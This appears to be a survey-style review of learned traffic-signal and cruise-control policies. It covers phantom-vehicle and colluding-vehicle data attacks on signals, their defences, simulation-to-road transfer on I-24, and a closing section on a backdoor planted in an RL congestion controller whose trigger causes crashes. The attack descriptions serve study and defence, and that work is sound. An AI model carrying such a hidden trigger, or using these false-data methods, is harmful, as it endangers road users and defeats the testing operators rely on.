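The intersection is real and has four approaches, each with two incoming lanes. The team simulated it in SUMO, a traffic simulator, with a road layout and traffic volumes calibrated to the site. The controller, a small network trained with PPO, receives 16 inputs, two for each of the eight lanes: the length of the queue and how long the car at the front has waited.

Every ten seconds the controller picks one of eight phases, each a set of traffic movements that can have a green light at the same time without conflicting. Keeping the current phase gives ten more seconds of green, while a change starts with three seconds of yellow, which leaves seven of green.

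The reward is the reduction in waiting and queues over one interval:

reward = (waiting before − waiting after) / 200 + (queue before − queue after) / 40

"Waiting" is the total waiting time, in seconds, of the cars at the front of the eight lanes, and "queue" is the total number of queued vehicles. If waiting falls from 100 to 60 seconds and the queue from 12 vehicles to 8, the reward is 40/200 + 4/40 = 0.3. If a car is waiting at the front of each of the cross street's four lanes, ten more seconds of unnecessary red add 40 seconds of waiting and lower the reward by 0.2.

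All reports were true during training. A long queue in the input therefore always consisted of cars that a green would release, and the network learned to give long queues a green. The policy no longer changes after training, so it cannot learn from a green that it wastes on a false queue. (Corrupting the training itself is a separate threat, which a later section covers.)

### Phantom queues

Saleh and colleagues assumed that the false reports concern only the northern approach and can only add vehicles to its queues. Ten phantom vehicles in each of the two northern lanes raised the average wait across the network from 5.3 to 15.4 seconds, and twenty per lane raised it to 27.2.

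With ten phantom vehicles per lane, drivers' average wait fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds on the northern approach and rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds on the other three. The northern approach's share of green time rose from 46% to 66%. The controller changed phase less often than before, and the share of time spent on yellow fell from 25% to 16%, so the false reports did not make the signal lose more time to switching.

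A real queue shrinks once it gets a green light, and the controller then serves another approach, but a phantom queue is still in the reports ten seconds later. The network's 16 inputs include neither the current signal phase nor how long it has lasted, and the network has no memory of earlier reports. It therefore cannot tell a queue that has not moved after 30 seconds of green from one that has just started to move.

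Keeping the signal policy secret is poor protection against false vehicle reports, because knowing how the controller works adds almost nothing to the damage an attacker can do. With ten phantom vehicles per lane, the average wait was about 17 seconds whether the attacker had full access to the network's weights or knew nothing about the controller. The false reports can change only two of the 16 inputs, the northern queue lengths, and can only raise them. Any sensible signal policy gives a longer queue more green time, so an attacker gains little from knowing the details. Knowledge mattered only in a hypothetical case where the attacker could change all the inputs in either direction, which raised the average wait to 56 seconds. No set of added vehicles could produce those inputs.

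The team trained five more controllers from different random starting points to check whether the original network was unusually vulnerable. Ten phantom vehicles per lane raised their average wait from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds. All five got worse, with waits between 10.0 and 13.3 seconds, but none reached the 15.4 seconds of the controller studied in detail, so that figure probably overstates the typical effect. (The paper's limitations paragraph still describes this test as future work, perhaps a leftover from an earlier draft.) Phantom vehicles also lengthened waits when the team changed the amount of traffic, from 2.9 to 10.8 seconds with 20% fewer cars and from 8.3 to 17.4 seconds with 20% more.

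How easily an attacker could do this on a real road depends on how the city collects the data. The controller receives totals for each lane, compiled from many messages. Saleh and colleagues assume that the attacker either controls the device that reports the totals for one approach or holds several vehicle identities. They explicitly do not claim that one authenticated car could pass for ten or twenty.

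### Why the harm is delay

The controller chooses among eight phases, none of which gives conflicting movements a green. Like the 10 mph mask in Tennessee, this constraint works no matter how inaccurate the traffic data are. It is simpler than the mask because the list of permitted actions never changes.

According to *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks* (Huang, Wong and colleagues, 2020), American signal cabinets also contain monitoring hardware that prevents conflicting greens whatever the software requests, and enforces a minimum and maximum length for each green. In Cologne, where the controller can choose the same phase any number of times in a row, a maximum would have guaranteed the other approaches a turn, though the northern lanes could still have received more green than they needed.

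The false reports are also less worrying when the learned controller is compared with ordinary signals. On the same simulated traffic, a signal with fixed timings gave an average wait of 38.9 seconds with no false reports. The learned controller gave a shorter average wait even with twenty phantom vehicles per lane, so operators who responded to an alarm by switching to the fixed timings would have made the wait longer.

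Fixed timings are a low standard, however. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) compared a learned controller with well-tuned actuated control, in which vehicle detectors determine how long a green light lasts. The learned controller reduced delay by 11% to 31%, depending on the movement. If the same ratio held in Cologne, the average wait under actuated control would be six to eight seconds, about half the misled controller's 15.4 seconds. The comparison is rough because the two results come from different intersections, but it suggests that false reports could easily cancel the benefit of learning.

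### How far learning is at fault

Drivers might send false reports to get a green light sooner. Qu, Tang and Ma (2021), in *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, simulated this on a Monaco road network with 30 learned signals. Of 493 cars, 30 belonged to a group whose members could each pose as up to ten vehicles. The researchers used reinforcement learning to coordinate the group's reports. Its members' average wait fell from 15.3 to 1.2 seconds, while everyone else's rose from 25.3 to 40.9. The total waiting time added for other drivers, about 7,200 seconds, was 17 times what the group saved.

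The cars did not need to learn anything to get most of this gain. The group's average wait fell to 2.0 seconds when every member simply claimed to be ten vehicles all the time. Qu and colleagues recommend updating the signals' policies frequently, because a group learning the policy by trial and error would need at least a year of real traffic. Frequent updates would do little against false reports that work without knowledge of the policy. Qu and colleagues also suggest stricter control of the certificates that let a car claim several identities, which addresses the cause more directly.

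Signals that use no machine learning have the same weakness. In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018) studied I-SIG, a system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation that sets signal timing from the expected arrival times of connected vehicles. In tests at real intersections in Arizona and California, I-SIG had reduced total delay by 26.6%. In simulation, false data from a single vehicle raised total delay by up to 68.1%, making it 23.4% higher than without I-SIG. In one simulated jam, left-turn lanes overflowed and blocked whole approaches, and 22% of vehicles took more than seven minutes to complete a trip that normally takes half a minute.

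Huang and colleagues then assumed that the attacker did not know I-SIG's control logic and had to infer it from the signal's behaviour. Total delay still rose by 19% in one test and 23% in another. These increases are much smaller than the near tripling of the wait in Cologne, but the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of learning, because the intersections and the number of false vehicles also differed, and I-SIG had a maximum green of 30 seconds.

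In both systems, the signal gives too much green to an approach with little real traffic. Any controller that favours long queues will do this when the queues are false. If three cars are waiting on one road and eight on the other, ten phantom cars on the first road will change the decision of both a learned policy and a one-line rule. By 2017, Płaczek and Bernas were already working on ways to detect phantom vehicles at traffic signals that used vehicle data (*Detection of malicious data in vehicular ad-hoc networks*).

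Learning does make the fault harder to locate. Chen and colleagues traced the worst I-SIG result to the developers' decision to limit planning because the roadside computer was too slow to plan far ahead. This limit let the last vehicle to arrive determine the whole plan. Engineers can change such a limit, but no single setting produces the priority that the Cologne policy gives to long queues. That priority also makes the policy useful.

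Learned controllers can also be more sensitive than fixed rules to inaccurate readings in general. In *MDRC*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several controllers with corrupted sensor data on simulated networks based on real cities. The table gives average travel times in seconds for one set of traffic data from Jinan, China. CoLight and MPLight are learned, while MaxPressure is a fixed rule that favours movements with long queues before the intersection and short ones after it.

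| Controller | Strong random noise | Two of four sensors lost |
|---|---|---|
| CoLight | 490 | 628 |
| MPLight | 506 | 1,061 |
| MaxPressure | 301 | 1,110 |
| Fixed timings, no sensors | 383 | 383 |

With noisy data, both learned controllers were slower than fixed timings, but MaxPressure was not. MaxPressure coped best with the noise in four of the five datasets from Jinan and Hangzhou and tied with MPLight in the fifth. It coped worst in all five when the sensors for the west–east road failed. The failed sensors read zero, so the road appeared empty, and a rule that serves queues had no basis for giving it a green light. Learning was therefore a disadvantage with noisy data but not with missing data. None of these tests used phantom vehicles, and nobody has yet compared learned and conventional signals under identical false reports.

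### Checking the reports

Saleh and colleagues did not test any defences. They recommend that future tests include an attacker who adapts to the defence, since a check that stops a fixed set of false reports may not stop others.

The simplest defence is a plausibility check, which tests whether a report is physically possible. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026) describes two such checks for reported positions. The receiver drops a report if the sender claims to be farther away than the radio can reach, or if the claimed distance differs too much from a rough estimate based on the radio signal. The sender receives no penalty. An earlier version did penalise senders, but noise made some true reports fail the checks, and honest vehicles lost trust. The receiver cannot apply the checks to forwarded reports because it never gets a signal from the original sender.

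Saleh and colleagues suggest checking reported queues against a limit on how fast a queue can plausibly grow. A busy lane carries roughly one car every two seconds, so its queue can gain about five cars between consecutive decisions by the Cologne controller. A jump of ten would fail the check. This limits how quickly a false queue can appear, but not how long it can become. The signal's own record could provide another check. If a lane has had 30 seconds of green and its reported queue has not shrunk, either something is blocking the road or the report is wrong.

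A roadside unit can also check the path a vehicle says it has taken. This can help detect a Sybil attack, in which one sender poses as many vehicles. *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2026) requires at least 90% of the reported positions to lie on the road between the previous roadside unit and the current one, leaving 10% for GPS and sensor errors. The check can expose invented positions that are off the road, but not a false path that follows the road.

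Misbehaviour detection means finding incorrect messages so that the network can exclude their senders. *VeReMi* (2018) introduced the first public dataset for comparing such systems, and researchers still use it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026), for instance, selects cases in which a vehicle sends false positions, random speeds or deliberately delayed messages. Phantom cars in a queue are probably harder to recognise than a car whose reported position jumps around, because standing still at a red light is normal.

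*Sybil-TraceGuard* (2026) argues that detecting false vehicles is only a temporary remedy unless the system also traces them to the physical sender, which could otherwise keep sending false reports under new identities.

### Training for bad data and repairing it

Another approach is to make the policy less sensitive to false input. In adversarial training, which *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as a widely used defence, the agent receives manipulated observations while it learns. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019) found that learned signal controllers also need to experience ordinary sensor failures during training to cope with them later. *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (2026) cites a related method that discourages a policy from reacting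 strongly to small changes in its input.

Ten phantom vehicles shift a queue input by a quarter of its scale, and a signal has to respond to a change that large when the cars are real. Because a phantom queue can produce the same observation as a real one, training can only make the policy respond less to long queues in general, which makes drivers in real queues wait longer. Adding the current phase and the last few queue lengths to the input would probably help more, because the network could then learn that a real queue shrinks during a green light.

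Research on other tasks also gives reason for caution. According to *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025), early attempts to train Atari agents on manipulated observations made them only slightly more robust. Later theoretical work raised the possibility that no policy is best in every state once an attacker can alter observations.

MDRC repairs the readings before they reach the controller and leaves the policy unchanged. It uses a diffusion model, a network that removes noise from data in a series of small steps. The model fills in missing readings from the working sensors, the preceding readings and the last signal phase. In the Jinan test described above, MDRC cut CoLight's average travel time from 490 to 289 seconds under strong noise, and from 628 to 307 with two sensors lost. Results varied between controllers, and on another Jinan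 dataset MDRC slightly increased MaxPressure's average travel time under the same noise, from 321 to 335 seconds. The repair takes about 28 milliseconds on a single graphics card, fast enough for a signal that updates every second.

Li and colleagues assume that a separate system has already flagged the readings as suspicious. They tested their method on noise and missing data. It probably would not remove a phantom queue, because the model moves unusual readings towards ordinary traffic, and a false queue of ten cars already looks ordinary.

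### Comparing reports with cameras

A camera at the intersection can detect vehicles without relying on their reports. Chen and colleagues recommended using sensors under the road operator's control to detect false data. Shen, Wan and colleagues, in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, built such a detector for I-SIG. The main difficulty is that traffic cameras detect vehicles only up to about 100 metres away, while the radios that send vehicle reports reach more than 300 metres.

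Within camera range, the detector compares each vehicle's reported position with the observed one. Beyond that range, it uses a standard model of how drivers follow the car in front. Starting from the vehicles that the camera has confirmed, it estimates where the next car should be, compares that with the report, and continues outwards. It then recalculates the signal plan with each of the most suspicious vehicles removed in turn. If removing a vehicle changes the expected delay by a large amount, the detector treats that vehicle's report as false.

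In simulation, this method detected at least 95% of the false data with a false-alarm rate of no more than 7%. When every car was connected, it made no errors. In live use, the detector has to wait several seconds for more camera images, but this delay matters little because the congestion in the I-SIG attacks took about 18 minutes to build up.

The phantom queues in Cologne should be easier to detect, because cameras would cover much of each queue. A standing car takes up about 7.5 metres including the gap, so ten cars fill 75 metres and twenty fill 150. A camera showing an empty lane would contradict either report. Recalculating the plan would be harder than with I-SIG, which estimates the delay for each plan it considers. The Cologne policy outputs only a phase, so engineers would need a simulator or the value network from training to estimate what difference a suspicious report makes.

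Cameras and other sensors can also have their view of the road blocked. Medam proposes a system for vehicles that checks reported positions against radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. When weather or buildings block these sensors, the system refers every message containing a position for further examination as a precaution, which causes more false alarms.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds. Suppose the 7% rate applies to individual vehicles and one vehicle in a thousand sends false data. The detector would then flag about 70 honest vehicles for every dishonest one. Leaving a flagged vehicle out of one signal decision would do little harm, but cancelling its certificate on that evidence alone would nearly always punish an honest driver.

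## Learned driving policies moved from simulation to real vehicles

In November 2022, researchers put 100 cars with experimental cruise control into rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, the highway where learned speed limits went live 16 months later. They wanted to damp stop-and-go waves by having a few cars drive more steadily than the traffic around them. Some of the cars ran a policy trained in simulation to do this. Piccoli (2023), in *Control of multi-agent systems*, called it the largest traffic experiment with automated vehicles on an open highway. Differences between the simulator and the road matter more for cruise control than for traffic signals, because a wrong acceleration can cause a crash, while a wrong signal phase delays drivers.

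### Stop-and-go waves on a ring road

In dense traffic, a stop-and-go wave can start when one driver brakes slightly. The next driver reacts a moment later and has to brake harder, and this repeats down the line until someone stops. The wave moves backwards because cars leave it at the front while others join at the back. A Japanese experiment with about 20 cars on a circular track showed that this can happen without a merge, a lane change or an obstacle.

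In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), Stern, Cui and colleagues repeated the experiment in Arizona with 21 or 22 cars on a single-lane ring 260 metres around. They told the drivers to close any gap that opened in front of them, and waves appeared in every run. They then switched one car to automatic speed control while a person continued to steer.

The car followed FollowerStopper, a hand-written rule that holds a set speed while the gap ahead is large, moves towards the speed of the car ahead as the gap shrinks, and stops the car when the gap is very short. If the set speed matches the average speed of the traffic, the gap grows when the car ahead speeds up and shrinks when it slows down, so the driver behind has much less to react to.

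When the controlled car's set speed was 7.5 m/s (27 km/h), the standard deviation of all the cars' speeds fell from 3.31 to 0.64 m/s, and fuel consumption fell from 24.6 to 14.1 litres per 100 km. Hard braking almost disappeared. At 8 m/s the controlled car was faster than the traffic, kept catching up with the car ahead, and a traffic wave returned. A trained driver told to hold 14 and later 16 mph also cut fuel consumption, by 22%, so neither learning nor automation was necessary to smooth the traffic.

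These figures come from the best interval of each run. The reported 14% rise in traffic flow is less convincing than the fuel result, because the highest flow in that run came after the team had switched FollowerStopper off. The ring also makes the task easier, since no other driver can overtake or move into the gap.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024) write in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* that a group at Berkeley later trained a controller that reproduced the ring result in simulation. Researchers from both projects then worked together on the highway test.

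### Training on recorded drives

A full highway simulator needs careful calibration of its roads, drivers and lane changes. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, avoided most of this work by recording real drives. An instrumented car recorded its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them on 14.5 km of I-24. In the simulation, the first vehicle replays one of these recordings, and the controlled car and 24 simulated human drivers follow it in a single lane.

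The simulated drivers follow a standard formula, the Intelligent Driver Model. With the team's settings it is

acceleration = 1.3 × [1 − (v/35)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

where v is the speed in m/s, s the gap to the car ahead in metres and s\* the gap the driver wants. When both cars travel at the same speed, s\* is 2 + 1.24v, and it grows when the driver is closing in. At 15 m/s the driver wants 20.6 metres. With a gap of 30 metres the driver accelerates at about 0.6 m/s², and with a gap of 15 metres the driver brakes at about 1.2 m/s². The team chose settings that make small disturbances grow from car to car below 18 m/s, because otherwise there would be no waves to smooth.

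The team trained two kinds of policy with PPO. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes the simpler kind, which outputs an acceleration between −3 and 1.5 m/s². Training used 50-second pieces of four recordings with many waves and took about six hours on 90 processors.

This policy receives the car's own speed, the speed of the vehicle ahead and the gap between them, all of which ordinary cruise control radar can supply. It also receives target speeds for the car's current position and for points 200 metres, 500 metres and 1 km ahead. A program on a central server, the Speed Planner, calculates these targets from commercial traffic data, which average all lanes over roughly half a mile and arrive about three minutes late. A car at 15 m/s takes just over a minute to travel 1 km, so the data for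 that point are about four minutes old when the car reaches it. In the highway test, the planner could also use reports that each car in the fleet sent every second.

Lichtlé and colleagues trained on the delayed data that had been available during each recorded drive, so the policy had to cope with the delay during training. The policy did not depend heavily on the planner's targets. When it controlled one car in 25, it raised average miles per gallon on the recording with the strongest waves by 20.0% with the planner and 16.9% without it.

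Other parts of the simulation were less realistic. Accelerations took effect instantly, all the human drivers obeyed one formula, and nobody changed lanes during training. When Lichtlé and colleagues added lane changes for the evaluation, the 20.0% gain fell to 15.4%, and on another recording it fell from 17.0% to 8.4%. Simulated drivers had moved into the gaps that the controlled cars needed for absorbing waves. (A 15.4% gain in miles per gallon is a saving of about 13% in fuel.)

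### The reward and the gap limits

The acceleration policy's reward is a sum of four penalties:

reward = −0.06 × fuel − 0.02 × a² − 0.6 × (1 if the gap is outside its limits) − 0.005 × time gap

"Fuel" is the current fuel consumption averaged over the controlled car and the 24 cars behind it, a is the controlled car's acceleration, and the time gap is the distance to the leader divided by the controlled car's speed. A policy that minimised only the first two terms could stop the car. The last two terms discourage this, although the time-gap term no longer applies once the car has almost stopped.

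Two rules can replace the policy's action. If the gap exceeds 120 metres or six seconds of travel, whichever is longer, the car has to accelerate at 1.5 m/s² so that it doesn't hold up traffic. The other rule, the failsafe, makes the car brake at 3 m/s² when it would reach its leader within six seconds. This calculation overstates the car's speed by about 13% plus 1 m/s. Otherwise two cars driving at 30 m/s one metre apart would pass the test, because the gap between them isn't shrinking. With the overstated speed, they must be at least 30 metres apart to pass.

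The failsafe does not guarantee safety. If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 30 metres apart, and the leader makes an emergency stop at 8 m/s², it stops after 56 metres. The following car then has 86 metres in which to stop, but braking at 3 m/s² it needs 150. Jang and colleagues describe the limits as a soft constraint that mainly improves training, and note that cars on the road have many other failsafes.

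The penalty of 0.6 for leaving the gap limits trains the policy to avoid situations in which a rule would take over. This also makes the rules harder to evaluate. If the rules rarely act in simulation, the reason may only be that the policy has learned to stay within the limits in traffic like its training data.

### The policy on the highway

For the 100-car test, Jang and colleagues deployed the other kind of policy, which works through the car's own adaptive cruise control. Its action is a pair of settings, a speed and a following gap, like those a driver chooses with buttons on the steering wheel. This suited the fleet. Lee and colleagues list three models, of which the Toyota RAV4 accepted acceleration commands while the Nissan Rogue and Cadillac XT5 accepted only cruise control settings. (Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency*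 (2022) mentions only Rogues.)

The manufacturer's system still controls braking and acceleration. If the policy sets the speed to 70 mph behind a slow truck, the cruise control keeps its set distance from the truck. The policy can select a longer gap or a lower speed, but not a gap below the car's minimum setting. This protection does not depend on how well the policy was trained, but it is limited by the quality of the cruise control and its radar. It does not prevent merely unhelpful behavior, such as driving far too slowly.

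The deployed controller combined one policy for low speeds with another for high speeds. It was tested in simulations with 4% of vehicles under control. On an uncongested road, the low-speed policy alone cut fuel consumption by 25%, largely by slowing traffic from 72 to 52 mph. The combined controller used the high-speed policy there, which kept traffic at 72 mph and saved no fuel. In a traffic wave, the combined controller cut fuel consumption by 18% or 23%, depending on the version of the Speed Planner, while average speed fell by about 2%. At a bottleneck, it saved only 3% of fuel but let about 15% more vehicles through.

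Human drivers were the last safeguard. The automation controlled only speed, so a person had to steer. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary et al., 2023) describes the arrangement in one RAV4, which ran a hand-designed controller during the same test. The controller worked only while the driver had cruise control switched on, and it could engage only above 20 mph. It could disengage when another car cut in closely or the car ahead braked very hard, and the driver then took over.

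That restriction is a drawback for a system meant for stop-and-go traffic. When the controller had disengaged and traffic was expected to stay below 20 mph, the driver imitated the controller by hand while a researcher in the passenger seat monitored the commands on a computer. The RAV4's behavior in the slowest traffic may therefore partly reflect a person's driving.

### What the highway test measured

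Hayat and colleagues used the I-24 MOTION cameras to track the cars around this RAV4 on the morning of 16 November. In one wave, the variance in speed was 19.6 m²/s² among cars up to 1,400 metres ahead of the RAV4 and 9.4 m²/s² among cars up to 400 metres behind it, a fall of 52%. The same wave continued through the whole stretch in a lane without a controlled car, which makes it less likely that the wave was dying out anyway.

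The effect was much weaker than on the ring. The 52% fall in variance is a fall of about 31% in standard deviation, compared with 81% for the best interval on the ring. Oscillations also came back about 600 metres behind the car, and over the full 1,400 metres behind it, the variance was 5% higher than ahead. If cars in congested traffic are about 20 metres apart, 600 metres of lane holds 30 cars. Keeping a whole lane smooth would then take about one controlled car in 30 (3.3%), slightly more than the 1 to 3% the team expected in the test.

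This is good evidence that one car can weaken a wave in real traffic. But it comes from a single wave and a hand-designed controller, so it cannot show whether the learned policy did the same. The comparison also didn't measure fuel consumption or how many vehicles the road carried.

The fuel savings given above for the learned policies are simulated. Before the main test, the team had driven four cars with learned controllers on I-24 and then replayed the movements of those cars and the cars ahead of them in the simulator. Jang and colleagues report that the results matched well. The replay can test how a controlled car responds to a real car ahead, but the drivers behind it are still simulated, and most of the claimed benefit comes from them. Lichtlé and colleagues acknowledge that results from real roads are difficult to gather and that their policy needs further field tests.

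The RAV4 also had a sensing problem that the simulator did not include. On hills and curves, its radar sometimes lost the car ahead, and the controller could then greatly overestimate the gap. Hayat and colleagues had the controller hold the last measured gap and speed, then gradually increase the assumed gap. If the controller had held the old values indefinitely, the RAV4 could have kept driving slowly, with the car ahead too far away for the radar to find it again.

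The learned acceleration policy could have had similar trouble. When no leader is present, the policy receives an arbitrarily large number as the gap, and the gap-closing rule makes the car accelerate. A lost radar signal gives the policy the same input as an empty road. The policy in the 100-car test reduces this risk by leaving the following distance to the manufacturer's cruise control.

Later work has used the I-24 recordings to study other drivers more closely. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) derives more than 500,000 vehicle trajectories from MOTION data to estimate how much pollution smoother traffic could avoid. It does not measure the reduction achieved by any controller.

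*Incorporating Ephemeral Traffic Waves in A Data-Driven Framework for Microsimulation in CARLA* (2025) replays recorded traffic waves around a simulated car in CARLA, a driving simulator. In one scenario, the simulator's drivers left the carpool lane for less congested lanes, and traffic flowed better than it had on the real road. A researcher testing a wave-damping policy in this setup could easily credit the policy with an improvement those drivers had produced.

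Counting only nearby vehicles can also make a driving policy look better than it is. *Ego2Flow*, a benchmark from November 2026, measures a policy by its effect on all the traffic, including vehicles still waiting to enter the simulated road. A policy that smooths traffic by leaving huge gaps would therefore lose points for the queue it causes at the entrance.

### Training with noise and adversaries

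Before the highway tests, researchers tried policies on model cars, which can collide without hurting anyone. In a 2019 study, Jang and others trained cars to approach a roundabout in simulation, then used the policy on a scale-model road without further training, which is called zero-shot transfer. They added random noise to the observations and actions during training so that the policy would not depend on perfect readings and perfectly executed commands. According to Zhang and colleagues, travel time was 5% shorter with this policy than with one trained without noise.

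The follow-up, *Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer* (2019), replaced random noise with adversarial training (described earlier for traffic signals), which uses disturbances designed to harm the policy. Zhang and colleagues report that this worked better. Both methods address errors in sensing and in carrying out commands. They help less when other drivers behave in unfamiliar ways, because a driver who cuts in changes the actual situation as well as the measurement of it.

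A policy trained this way can still fail when conditions differ enough from training. Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, trained several wave-damping policies with a cost limit of 20, where the cost relates to the risk of rear-end collisions. They then tested them in simulated conditions outside the training range:

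| Training method | Cost in new conditions (limit 20) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed set of conditions | 31.0 | 284 |
| Randomly varied conditions | 21.6 | 405 |
| Adversarial observations | 27.8 | 366 |
| Pessimistic safety estimate (SPiDR) | 18.5 | 280 |
| Han and Feng's adaptive method | 16.8 | 365 |

Random variation gave the highest reward but slightly exceeded the cost limit. Adversarial training exceeded the limit by much more, but its cost had already averaged 21.0 during training, so new conditions explain only part of the excess.

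Han and Feng's policy adapts after deployment. A second network estimates from recent driving what kind of environment the car is in, and the policy uses this estimate as an extra input. At first, when the estimate is poor, the policy gives more weight to the worst outcomes it predicts. It becomes less cautious as data accumulate. The safety argument starts from a bound on the expected cost:

expected cost ≤ d + L × ε

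Here d is the cost limit, ε is the error in the estimate of the environment, and L measures how strongly the cost depends on that error. If the extra caution lowers the expected cost by at least L × ε, the policy stays within the limit.

The proof assumes that the real road lies within the range of conditions simulated in training. Han and Feng also use simulations to work out how much caution is needed, so the guarantee depends on the simulator. Like any cost limit, the guarantee covers only the average. They have not yet tested the method on real vehicles.

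### Collisions between model cars

*Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab* (Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much worse the same policies perform as conditions become more realistic. The laboratory, in Germany, has 1:18 scale cars, each 22 cm long, on a road map with an intersection, a highway loop and ramps. The policies choose each car's speed and steering angle. The team trained them with MAPPO on four simulated cars, using only the intersection, then tested them on the whole map without further training.

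The tests took place in three settings. The first was the training simulator, which has no noise or delay. The second was a digital twin, a more detailed simulation that adds sensor and actuation errors and a vehicle model fitted to recordings of the real cars. The third was the real track, where a ceiling camera locates the cars. Each setting had 27 runs of 18 seconds with three cars.

| | Training simulator | Digital twin | Model cars |
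|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions between cars, per 100 m | 0.37 | 2.10 | 4.49 |
| Distance driven outside the lane, per 100 m | 46.0 m | 38.8 m | 41.1 m |
| Average distance from lane centre | 5.0 cm | 4.1 cm | 4.4 cm |
| Average speed | 0.76 m/s | 0.77 m/s | 0.73 m/s |

The collision rate was 12 times as high on the track as in the simulator. On the track, there was one collision every 22 metres, or about 100 car lengths. Speed and lane keeping hardly changed or even improved, so measuring only those would not have revealed the increase in collisions.

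Beerwerth and colleagues attribute the better lane keeping to an extra control layer. In the simulator, the policy's commands move the car directly. In the other two settings, the policy's output becomes a short planned path, and a separate controller steers the car along it, which smooths jerky commands. The software builds the path by applying the policy repeatedly to predicted positions, so several steering decisions can rest on a forecast instead of a new measurement.

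This makes the rise from 0.37 in the simulator to 2.10 in the twin hard to interpret. The noise, the delays and the new control layer were all added at once, and any of them could have caused collisions. The twin and the track are easier to compare because they use the same control layer, so they differ only in what the twin fails to reproduce about the cars' movements, the camera's errors and the delays. But results on the track varied widely between runs, with an average of 4.49 and a standard deviation of 6.26. With only 27 runs in each setting, the difference between the twin and the track could be due to chance. The rise from the simulator to the twin is less likely to be due to chance.

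The cars kept their lanes poorly even in the simulator, so the policies had problems before they ran on real hardware. The policies had not been trained on the loop or the ramps, and the benchmark does not separate the effect of unfamiliar roads from that of unfamiliar vehicles. The benchmark also has no safety filter. A later section covers a filter that two of the same researchers tested on unseen simulated maps.

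A real road would be harder in several ways. The team first tried five model cars, but they collided so often that people had to keep stepping in, so the benchmark used three. The ceiling camera supplies every car's position, so no car has to detect a neighbour with its own sensors or wait for a radio message. All the cars also run the same policy, as they did in training, so none has to deal with a human driver.

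## A hidden trigger planted in a learned congestion controller

A learned controller can do well in every driving test and still contain a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that someone planted during training. The controller behaves normally until its input contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger. In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) gave what they believe was the first demonstration of a backdoor in a controller that smooths traffic.

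An accomplice produces the trigger pattern by controlling the speed and position of a real car in front of the automated one. The input is therefore accurate, unlike the reports of nonexistent cars that misled the Cologne signal, so comparing reports with camera images would reveal nothing wrong.

### The normal controller

Wang and colleagues used the SUMO simulator to model 21 cars, one of them automated, on a single-lane ring 230 metres around. The automated car's policy receives the position and speed of that car and of the car ahead, and outputs an acceleration. One part of the reward rises as all the cars approach a desired speed, and the other rises as their speeds change less from one step to the next. The reward therefore favours steady traffic around the whole ring rather than the automated car's own progress.

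The team let stop-and-go waves develop for 100 seconds before switching on the controller, which removed them in about 50 seconds. After that, the cars drove at about 3.8 m/s (14 km/h) with gaps of about 5 metres.

A second track had two lanes with 21 cars in each. The policy could change lanes on this track, and it also received data on the cars ahead and behind in both lanes. It learned to switch lanes rapidly, which reduced the waves in both.

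### What the trigger did

The team planted two backdoors, one meant to cause congestion and the other to make the automated car hit the car in front. They tested the congestion backdoor only on the single-lane track.

| Scenario | Controller with the backdoor | Normal controller in the same situation | Result of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion, one lane | Brakes at 2.1 m/s², then speeds up again | Accelerates very gently | Waves return after about 25 seconds and some cars stop |
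| Crash, one lane | Accelerates towards the car ahead | Brakes at 3.0 m/s² | Both cars stop and block the whole ring |
| Crash, two lanes | Accelerates slightly | Brakes at 1.0 m/s² | One lane stops and waves form in the other |

The single-lane crash happened in all 20 simulations the team ran from different starting conditions. The team reports no success rate for the other two scenarios.

Without the trigger, the backdoor had almost no visible effect. The team switched the controller on at three different times, for 400 seconds each time. Its average total reward was 468.2, which is 0.2% below the normal controller's 469.2. The largest drop in any of the experiments was 1%. Two training runs without a backdoor would probably differ by at least that much.

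Wang and colleagues also checked whether the network was vulnerable because it had overfitted its training data. They repeated the single-lane crash test with a penalty on large network weights, a standard remedy for overfitting. Normal driving did not get worse, and the trigger still caused a crash.

For the attack to work, someone must tamper with the policy before its operator installs it, which is most plausible when a company buys a trained policy from a supplier. A driver must also be next to the automated car at the right moment. The congestion backdoor may not be worth the effort, because a driver who only wants to cause a jam could simply brake hard. The crash backdoor offers an attacker more, because many countries blame the driver behind for a rear-end collision, which is why the paper calls it an insurance attack.

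### Why ordinary tests miss it

A normal test lets the controller drive for a long time and averages its performance. On the ring, even a long test covers few situations, because speeds and gaps hardly change once the waves have gone.

Testers can usually tolerate an accidental fault that appears once in a million decisions, because it will be about as rare on the road. They cannot assume the same of a backdoor, because an attacker can produce the pattern that triggers it at will. A low failure rate in random tests is therefore a poor guide to how often the controller will fail under attack.

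Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, trained two agents, one normal and one with a backdoor, to cross a small grid without stepping into lava. In 1,000 test games without the trigger, both succeeded about 95% of the time.

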